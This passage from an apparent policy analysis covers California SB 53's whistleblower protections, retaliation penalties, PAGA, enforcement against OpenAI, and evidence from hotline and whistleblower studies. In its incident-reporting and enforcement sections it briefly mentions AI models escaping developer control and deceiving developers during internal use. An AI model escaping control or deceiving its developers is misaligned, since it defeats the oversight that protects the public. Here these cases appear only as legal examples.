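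She has to keep her questions general, as AIWI intends. SB 53 does not list outside experts as recipients of protected reports, and OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. If she described an unreleased model in detail, she could lose her job before making a legally protected report. She can speak more freely to her own lawyer, though the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

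## What do civil penalties add?

California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million from a large frontier developer that lies publicly about a model's dangers. If the developer then fires the evaluator who reported the lie, the civil penalty for the firing is at most $10,000. The two penalties are in different codes, and legislators set them about two decades apart.

### The penalty for retaliation

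*CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (California Legislature, 2024), the state's general whistleblower law, makes an employer liable for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee who suffered the retaliation. In setting the amount, the Labor Commissioner must consider the type of violation, the economic or mental harm, and how much the retaliation would discourage colleagues from using their rights.

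The California Legislature's 2005 version of the section already capped the penalty at $10,000 and did not award the money to the employee. Prices have risen by more than half since then, so the penalty is now worth considerably less.

This $10,000 penalty applies only to violations of "this section", meaning section 1102.5. LawAI discusses it as though it also covered SB 53's whistleblower rules, but those are in section 1107.1, which sets no penalty of its own. If a company fires a safety researcher for warning of a danger that breaks no law, she can't claim the $10,000. She would have to rely on another statute, which could provide only a tiny sum.

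### What the Private Attorneys General Act adds

The California Legislature's *Labor Code Private Attorneys General Act of 2004* (2025), usually called PAGA, lets employees sue for civil penalties that the state's labour agencies could otherwise collect. It also sets a default penalty for Labor Code violations that have no civil penalty of their own, which should include violations of section 1107.1. The default is $100 for each affected employee per pay period. It falls to $50 for a brief, isolated violation and rises to $200 if the employer acted maliciously, fraudulently or oppressively. The state keeps 65 per cent of the penalties and the employees share the rest.

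A court could treat the dismissal of one researcher as an isolated event. The penalty would then be $50, and her share would be $17.50.

PAGA could matter much more when a company breaks the same rule for many people. If a large developer with 300 covered employees has no anonymous channel, and all 300 count as affected, the penalty for a year of 26 pay periods would be $780,000 (300 × 26 × $100). The company might argue that the missing channel affected only employees who had something to report, and the act does not settle this. A contract that illegally stops 300 covered employees from reporting would raise the same question.

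The company could also reduce the penalty. PAGA caps it at 30 per cent if the employer takes all reasonable steps to comply within 60 days of receiving notice of the claim, and an employer that also fixes the violation generally owes nothing. If the violation is a missing reporting channel, this would be a good result, because employees need the channel more than a few hundred dollars each.

Before suing under California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), an employee must file a notice with the state's Labor and Workforce Development Agency, pay $75 and usually wait about two months. PAGA does not allow lawsuits over most failures to post or give required notices, so an employee could not use it to sue her company for never telling covered employees about their rights.

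An arbitration agreement may not keep the whole case out of court. In *Adolph v. Uber Technologies* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an employee who must arbitrate her own PAGA claim can still pursue PAGA claims in court on behalf of her colleagues. A dispute over a missing anonymous reporting channel could therefore produce a public ruling on who counts as a covered employee.

PAGA also covers section 1102.5, but it is unclear who would get the penalty. Section 1102.5 awards it to the employee, while PAGA gives most of it to the state. An employee would receive all of a $10,000 penalty under the first rule but only $3,500 under the second, so she would do better to claim it directly from the Labor Commissioner if she can.

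### The penalty for breaking SB 53's safety rules

The million-dollar penalty is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does any of the following:

- It fails to publish or send the state a document that the act requires.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement that the act forbids.
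- It fails to report a critical safety incident.
- It fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for this penalty. PAGA doesn't apply, because it enforces the Labor Code. Under the section, an employee whose report led to the case gets no share of the penalty. Smaller frontier developers violate the act if they lie about catastrophic risk, but they do not owe this penalty.

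Retaliation is not on the list of violations that carry civil penalties. A company could bring it within the penalty section by promising in its framework not to retaliate, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to put that promise in a separate policy, where breaking it would cost the company far less.

Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

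The penalties for retaliation are similar in New York and Illinois, while the European Union allows much larger fines for breaches of its AI rules.

| | Retaliation | Breach of AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| California | Up to $10,000 under section 1102.5, or PAGA's default penalty under section 1107.1 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Up to $10,000 under section 740 | From January 2027, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
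| Illinois | $10,000 under the Whistleblower Act | From January 2027, large civil penalties, but not for breaking SB 315's whistleblower rules |
| European Union | Each member state decides; Ireland allows fines of up to €250,000 and two years in prison | For providers of general-purpose models, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Would these sums deter a company?

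For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's threshold for a large developer, a $10,000 penalty is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue and a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent. If the company's revenue grows to $50 billion, a $1 million penalty falls to 0.002 per cent.

Whether a penalty deters a company depends more on how it compares with what the company gains by breaking the rule, and on how likely the company is to be caught. Suppose a company gains $2 million by skipping a test that its framework promises and releasing a model a week early, then publicly claims that it ran the test. Those two violations carry a maximum penalty of $2 million. Even if the company were certain to pay the maximum, it would only break even.

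The company may pay nothing. If the state catches one such company in ten, the average cost is $200,000, a tenth of the gain. Under the earlier $10 million cap, the average would have been $2 million, enough to cancel the gain.

Employees can make a company more likely to be caught, because an outsider would find it hard to learn that a test never took place. If protecting employees raised the chance of being caught from 10 to 50 per cent, the average cost under the present cap would rise from $200,000 to $1 million. Whistleblower protections and penalties therefore strengthen each other. Together they still wouldn't be enough in this example, though the company would also have to consider its reputation, customers and possible lawsuits.

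Retaliation is different because the victim always knows about it, but the company may still avoid paying because she may never sue, or may sue and lose. Suppose it fires an engineer whose unvested shares are worth $2 million, and there is a one-in-four chance that she sues, wins and recovers the full value. Her damages then cost the company $500,000 on average, 200 times the $2,500 that a $10,000 penalty would add.

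The company may also gain from firing her, since unvested shares normally return to it. Without a lawsuit, it keeps $2 million in shares. LawAI is surely right that a $10,000 penalty will not deter a large developer, but that a lawsuit for damages might.

### Why a company should want early warnings

SB 53's larger penalties can help employees indirectly, because they give the company a financial reason to listen.

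Suppose an evaluator notices on Monday that an outside test promised in the framework has not taken place, and the company plans to release the model on Friday. If she speaks up, the company can run the test or postpone the release without having broken any rule. If she says nothing because she saw what happened to the last person who complained, the company violates its framework on Friday and may also publish a false statement about the test. Its directors may not know about either, but the duty to follow the framework has no exception for ignorance.

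An employee's warning could save the company up to $2 million in penalties. A sensible board would see retaliation against that employee as expensive, because it would discourage future warnings.

However, the board does not usually decide whom to dismiss. A head of product whose bonus depends on a Friday release may wish an employee had never raised a violation, since he will not pay the penalty if it comes to light a year later. SB 53 counters this by requiring companies to send directors reports from the anonymous channel every quarter, but a quarterly report can easily arrive after the release.

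### When a report starts the 15-day clock

The penalties may give managers a reason not to want employees to report incidents that have already happened. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, but does not define discovering. The 15 days do not start until the company discovers the incident, and an employee's written report may be the evidence that it has done so.

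Suppose an evaluator learns on 1 June that a model escaped its developer's control and caused an injury. She writes to her manager on 5 June, and an internal investigation confirms the facts on 30 June. The deadline could be any of three dates:

- If the company discovers what any responsible employee knows, it must report by 16 June.
- If a manager has to know, the deadline is 20 June.
- If the company has to confirm the incident first, it has until 15 July, and a slower investigation would give it longer still.

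The last reading is the least convincing, because SB 53 lets a developer amend its report when it discovers more information. This suggests that legislators expected the first report before the investigation ended. The first reading has some support in California's Civil Code, which generally treats an employer as knowing what its employees know and ought to pass on. Federal health privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered once the organisation would have known of it through reasonable diligence, which avoids much of the difficulty. Legislators could add a similar sentence to SB 53.

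Until a court decides, a manager might ask staff to telephone rather than write, which would make it harder for the Attorney General to prove when he learned what they told him. But the evaluator is better off writing, because if the company later fires her, a dated message will help her show that her manager knew about her report.

A written warning can also expose the company to a penalty for false statements. If executives read a detailed report that a model is not under control and say a week later that it is, they will have trouble using the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

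This problem has limits. A warning about a danger that has not yet caused an incident usually doesn't trigger a reporting deadline. Reporting an incident also does a company fairly little harm, since SB 53 sets no penalty for having one and keeps the reports out of public records. A company has the most financial reason to hide an incident when nobody outside is likely to notice it, for example when a model deceives its developer during internal use, and much less when the victim is another company with its own security team.

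The dispute over the Hugging Face attack shows how much the date of discovery can matter. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of trouble in the preceding weeks. If the attack was a critical safety incident, when the time limit began could depend on whether OpenAI ignored those signs or missed them, since arguably only a company that ignored them had discovered something. Weak monitoring would then give a company more time, unless its framework had promised better monitoring.

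It is doubtful that the attack was a critical safety incident. No deaths or injuries are known, so it would probably qualify only if a model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Enforcement in the first year

The Attorney General does not appear to have brought a public case for SB 53's own penalties in 2026. The closest case is his lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, court orders, and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

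The total penalty at $2,500 per violation depends on how the court counts violations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the state also alleges misleading statements, and a court might count each time OpenAI made one as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

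The Unfair Competition Law has other advantages for the state. It has no 50-casualty threshold, and it lets a court order a company to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty section allows only monetary penalties. The state can also use it to enforce other statutes, because it forbids "unlawful" business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, the same conduct could also violate SB 53.

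The case also shows why the state needs information from insiders. When OpenAI received a subpoena earlier in the autumn, it said it would provide information about the incident. The state's lawyers say OpenAI answered their subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The Attorney General's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

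An OpenAI employee in California who responds has a better legal position than most whistleblowers. She could easily show reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI broke the law, since the state itself alleges that it did. She should still see a lawyer before handing over documents, because section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets.

Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, but some are suing under another law to change companies' conduct. In November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They seek a court order but no penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot collect under the Unfair Competition Law either.

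More cases may follow as the state gains expertise. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that the Attorney General planned to hire "investigative technologists". Investigators who can read test logs would make violations easier to detect. In the earlier example, doubling the chance of being caught raises the average cost of a violation as much as doubling the penalty.

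### Proposals for stronger penalties

The simplest change would be to tie penalties to revenue, as the EU does. A 3 per cent penalty would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue and $1.5 billion for one with $50 billion, an amount no company could treat as a routine expense. One objection is that revenue may have little to do with the harm. Alphabet, for example, could face a penalty based mostly on its advertising business. Very large penalties would also make the discovery problem worse, because managers would have more to lose from a written report.

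Daily penalties might work better than a single penalty for unreported incidents. Under SB 53, a company that misses the 15-day deadline has probably committed one violation, whether it reports a day late or a year late. After the deadline, it has little financial reason to report, except that a court may treat long concealment as more severe. The draft Great American AI Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a company that had already missed the deadline would still save money by reporting.

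Another proposal is to make managers personally liable for retaliation, since they may have their own motives for it, such as a product head's bonus that depends on a release. British law already does this to some extent. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal in London held two directors of an oil company personally liable for losses from a whistleblower's dismissal. But managers might become afraid to dismiss anyone who had filed a report, however bad that person's work. Unless the law forbade it, companies might also promise to cover their managers' costs, which would remove much of the deterrent.

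California could pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their reports. AB 2021, a state bill introduced in 2026, proposed awards of 15 to 33 per cent of fines for privacy violations. The bill did not cover reports about catastrophic risk, but legislators could add similar awards to SB 53.

At those rates, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 would produce an award of $150,000 to $330,000. That is about three to seven months' income at the median pay Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic's engineers. Few employees would risk a career for that amount, though it could support someone through a long job search. A $15 million penalty would produce an award of $2.25 million to $4.95 million, which could make up for losing a large equity grant.

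Large awards might tempt an employee to let a violation grow before reporting it, or to skip the internal channel when a quick conversation would have solved the problem. Legislators could reduce this temptation by giving full awards to people who reported internally first. An employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law would receive no award, because there would be no penalty to share.

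## What does evidence from other industries show?

No published study appears to have measured the effects of SB 53, which has been in force for less than a year and covers a handful of companies. The closest evidence comes from research on fraud, workplace safety and company hotlines.

### Hotlines and later lawsuits

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through internal channels at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, the vendor that also runs Anthropic's anonymous channel. Stubben and Welch measured how actively each company's staff used its channel and looked at what happened to the company afterwards.

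*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier version of the study. It compares companies whose use of internal reporting channels differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one more active than five in six others. The more active company had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years the differences grew to 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. Welch has also found that companies with healthy channels pay fewer and smaller fines, according to Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch*.

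These differences are modest: a company with 25 pending lawsuits would have had about one fewer the next year. The differences are also only associations. A well-managed company may both encourage its staff to speak up and give people less reason to sue it, in which case the channel may have prevented nothing. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker governance used their channels less, which makes this explanation more plausible. But a company with more problems should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide any benefit from the channel. The researchers couldn't randomly give some companies a better hotline, so they couldn't separate these effects.

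The study gives directors a good reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news. This matters under SB 53 because a large developer's directors now receive reports every quarter and may be tempted to see a quarter without any as a success.

### What anonymous reports lead to

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) has the largest recent set of hotline figures, covering 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in showing that they work, and its customers may take reporting more seriously than other companies do. Most of the figures below are medians across organisations.

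| Measure | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
| Share of reports that were anonymous | 55 per cent |
| Anonymous reporters who returned to the system at least once | 31 per cent |
| Named reports that investigators confirmed at least in part | 50 per cent |
| Anonymous reports that investigators confirmed at least in part | About a third |
| Time to close a case | 28 days |

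A second vendor, Safecall (2026), found almost the same share of anonymous reports, 56 per cent.

Anonymous reports are clearly worth investigating if about a third of them turn out to be at least partly right. But the true share is probably lower, because NAVEX leaves out cases that an organisation closed for lack of information. An investigator who cannot telephone the reporter is more likely to run out of information. At the typical organisation, more than two-thirds of anonymous reporters never go back to check on their reports, which makes this problem worse and means they would never have seen the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

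Most reports have little to do with danger. Nearly half concern workplace conduct, such as rudeness or discrimination, and only 0.69 per cent concern the quality and safety of products, the category closest to a warning about a dangerous model. At these rates a company with 2,000 employees would receive 33 reports a year, and one about product safety every four or five years. AI companies should expect more safety reports than that because they employ people to look for dangers, but their boards could still infer very little from a year without one.

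Investigators confirmed 69 per cent of reports about unsafe products, and only 18 per cent of these reports were anonymous. But they confirmed only 16 per cent of retaliation reports. Retaliation is hard to prove, a difficulty reflected in California's two-step test, but the company is also investigating its own managers in these cases. NAVEX urges boards to watch the confirmation rate for retaliation reports.

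### What happens when losing a job costs less

Researchers cannot easily measure fear of retaliation, so Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits. Workers lose less money from being fired when benefits are higher, but there is no obvious reason higher benefits would make factories more dangerous. If employees complain more often after benefits rise, the likely explanation is that they have less to fear.

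Employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator after such increases. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. This helps answer the common worry that strong protections lead employees who expect to be fired to invent complaints to make themselves harder to dismiss. The effects were strongest at companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor staff relations.

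*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* estimates, according to a seminar abstract, that a law which completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 per cent. No such law exists, so the researchers had to extrapolate from benefits that replace part of a person's pay for a limited time. A real law against retaliation, which an employee has to enforce through years of litigation, would presumably have a smaller effect.

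Unemployment benefits would make no difference at an AI company. California has long capped them at $450 a week, about 4 per cent of the median weekly pay that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic's engineers. The direction of the result is still useful. If even partly replacing lost wages leads to more complaints that prove correct, protecting an engineer's equity or visa might do the same.

Employees also stay silent for reasons other than retaliation. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees often do not know about regulators' whistleblower programmes or doubt that regulators will investigate. Employees who doubt this have little reason to take even a small risk by reporting.

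### How complaints to the Labor Department end

The Department of Labor's workplace safety agency, OSHA, investigates retaliation complaints under about twenty federal laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have AI employees file their complaints with the same department. As of May 2026, the latest outcomes on OSHA's website were for fiscal year 2023. The table combines six years of Sarbanes-Oxley cases because a single year has only 100 to 160.

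| Outcome | All laws, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency found for the employee | 23 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| Settled | 868 (24%) | 156 (19%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59%) | 466 (58%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15%) | 83 (10%) |
| Employee took the case to federal court | 42 (1%) | 89 (11%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 |

Only nine employees in six years won a finding in their favor under Sarbanes-Oxley, and about one in five who filed complaints got either a finding or a settlement. The finding rate exaggerates how badly employees do, because companies have good reason to settle the strongest cases before the agency rules on them. Some of the dismissed complaints were presumably weak or filed late. The figures also don't show how the 89 people who went to court fared or how much anyone received in a settlement.

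An AI employee should still expect a settlement at best from this process, and a different office might handle her complaint. In 2026, the Labor Department proposed that OSHA keep only complaints under the main workplace safety law and that complaints under the other whistleblower laws move elsewhere, according to JD Supra.

### Awards for reporting fraud

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone defrauds it, and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied 5,138 of these lawsuits, filed between 1994 and 2012. Most concerned health care or defence.

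One study tested whether larger awards to whistleblowers produce more and better cases. It used three rulings by federal appeals courts, each of which improved whistleblowers' financial prospects in one part of the country but not elsewhere. The study compared the change in lawsuits where a ruling applied with the change in other districts over the same years. Comparing only years with high and low awards would not have settled the question, because fraud itself might have changed in the meantime.

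Districts covered by a ruling received 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. The average district had about three a year, so this amounts to roughly one more every five years. The Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the cases, and the share it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 per cent. This suggests that larger awards didn't mainly attract baseless claims, because the department should have dropped more of those quickly. The study depends on only three rulings, though, and all of them raised existing awards, so it can't show what would happen if a state introduced awards for the first time. It also doesn't show whether larger awards deter fraud, because it counts only lawsuits.

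### What the SEC's figures can and cannot show

The SEC runs the best-known award programme. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* sets the latest year beside the three before it:

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | About $600 million | 784 |
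| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | About $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | About $158 million | 348 |

The number of tips the SEC receives overstates how widely its whistleblower programme is used. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and the same two sent more than 14,000 the year before. Without them, the totals would have been about 10,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. A state that opened a channel for AI workers would need some way to stop one person's repeated tips from crowding out everyone else's reports.

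Very few people receive an award. In 2026 the SEC paid 65 people an average of about $2.4 million each, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). A few very large payments can dominate such an average. In August, Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) described the year's average award as the smallest ever, but by the end of the year the average was about twice that of 2025.

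The fall in enforcement actions is a poor measure of how well the programme works, since the SEC's leaders say they chose to bring fewer cases. But it matters to whistleblowers, because a person who reports a fraud gets no award if the agency decides not to pursue it, however good her evidence.

### What whistleblowers lose

Dey and colleagues also found that in more than a third of cases, the employee's court papers said the company had fired them. Only 21 per cent described no retaliation. These are one side's allegations, from people who had already decided to sue.

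In the longer term, whistleblowers fared better than their reputation for ruined careers suggests. The researchers found career profiles for 89 people, who took about a year on average to find new work. The next job was as good or better for 52 per cent. About eight years after the lawsuit, 42 per cent worked in a different industry. People who never recovered may be less likely to keep a public profile, so this small sample probably overstates how well whistleblowers fare.

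For a larger group of up to 1,168 people, the researchers compared each whistleblower with a colleague of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. They estimated that whistleblowing reduced annual income by up to 8.6 per cent, or $6,500. The real losses could be considerably larger, because the estimate used the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so someone whose pay collapsed but who did not move would appear to have lost nothing.

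By comparison, a whistleblower could expect an award of about $140,000, enough to cover the estimated loss for more than 20 years. But that figure is also an average, and fewer than 30 per cent of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, so most people who sued probably bore the loss and received nothing.

### Do awards draw people away from internal channels?

Companies have long objected that awards encourage employees to take problems straight to the authorities when the company could have fixed them sooner. Their logic is reasonable, because if a supervisor corrects a false invoice the same afternoon, the government recovers no money and the employee gets no award.

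Most of the evidence suggests that larger awards don't discourage employees from reporting problems internally first. In most False Claims Act lawsuits filed by employees, the plaintiff had told the company first, and Dey and colleagues found no fall in that share where awards rose. They also cite a small study by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), in which nearly all the insiders had first tried to solve the problem internally. Many had not set out to sue and did so only after seeing how the company responded. In the cases Dey and colleagues studied, companies had mostly ignored the warning and had opened an investigation only 6 per cent of the time.

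Dey and colleagues could not tell whether an employee had given the company enough time to respond. Someone who emailed her manager on Monday and sued on Friday counts as having reported internally. Their data also leave out everyone whose company solved the problem, since they had no reason to sue. Companies' real record on internal reports must therefore be better than the 6 per cent figure suggests.

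Employees who skip internal reporting and go directly to the authorities do not seem to have weaker cases. Their lawsuits settled somewhat more often, at about 30 per cent compared with 25 per cent for employees who had reported internally first, and for similar amounts. Few explained their choice, but most of those who did cited fear of retaliation.

An award programme can also encourage internal reporting. The SEC may pay a larger percentage to a whistleblower who used their company's reporting channel first, and a smaller one to a whistleblower who interfered with it. In 2025 it reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long and none for interference, so delay seems to be the more common fault, at least among people who win awards.

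Only 2 to 4 per cent of the internal reports behind the False Claims Act lawsuits went through a formal hotline. Most people spoke to their supervisor or to senior managers. Hotlines might solve problems before anyone sues, or they might not work. Dey and colleagues cite a test by Soltes (2020) of 250 companies' hotlines, in which 20 per cent had some obstacle to reporting, such as a wrong telephone number. An AI company could quickly check its own hotline for such obstacles by filing a test report.

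### What carries over to AI companies

The finding that people report more when they lose less from retaliation should carry over to AI companies, because engineers and factory workers share the motive behind it, but the effect will not be the same size. A loss of $6,500 a year would hardly influence an engineer whose unvested shares are worth $2 million, and an award of $140,000 is about three months of the median pay cited for Anthropic's engineers. The average SEC award would be large enough to matter to her. But California could not offer such awards by copying the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million, because SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million.

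High pay could also make some AI employees more willing to report wrongdoing than the people in these studies, because an engineer with savings can get through a year without work more easily than a hospital clerk can. But she may not be able to find similar work afterward. Many of the fraud whistleblowers eventually changed industry, which an accountant can do without giving up accounting. A researcher who wants to study the most capable models has only a few possible employers.

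The hotline figures apply less well to AI companies because they come from much larger workforces. NAVEX's organisations have 19,000 employees on average, and almost any of them could have reported a rude manager. As in the earlier example, there may be only nine people who could have written a report about one test of one model, so promises of anonymity will be harder to believe. AI companies may therefore receive fewer or vaguer anonymous reports than other employers.

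Hotline reports also differ from AI safety warnings because they typically concern something that has already happened. The median gap between the incident and the report is eight days. An investigator can't check whether a model would help someone carry out an attack next year in the same way she can check whether a manager took money, and two competent experts may disagree about the same results. If companies judged safety warnings by the share that investigators confirm, they would score many sensible warnings as failures.

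The biggest obstacle to applying these studies to AI is that most of the benefits they measure, whether fines avoided, violations found or money recovered, depend on someone having broken a rule that an authority can enforce. Higher unemployment benefits led to more penalties because safety inspectors could visit the factory and knew what to look for. An evaluator who warns California's Attorney General about a lawful but dangerous release has no comparable inspector to rely on. The studies therefore give much stronger support for protecting reports that a company has broken SB 53 or its own published framework than for any prediction about warnings of lawful dangers.

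Better evidence would have to come from AI companies. There appears to be no representative survey of their staff, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative's interviews and survey reached people who were willing to talk to a whistleblower organisation. There are probably too few AI companies for researchers ever to repeat the statistical comparisons that worked for hospitals and factories. But researchers could learn a good deal from an anonymous annual survey that asked staff at every frontier developer the same questions, including whether they had seen a danger they did not report, and why.
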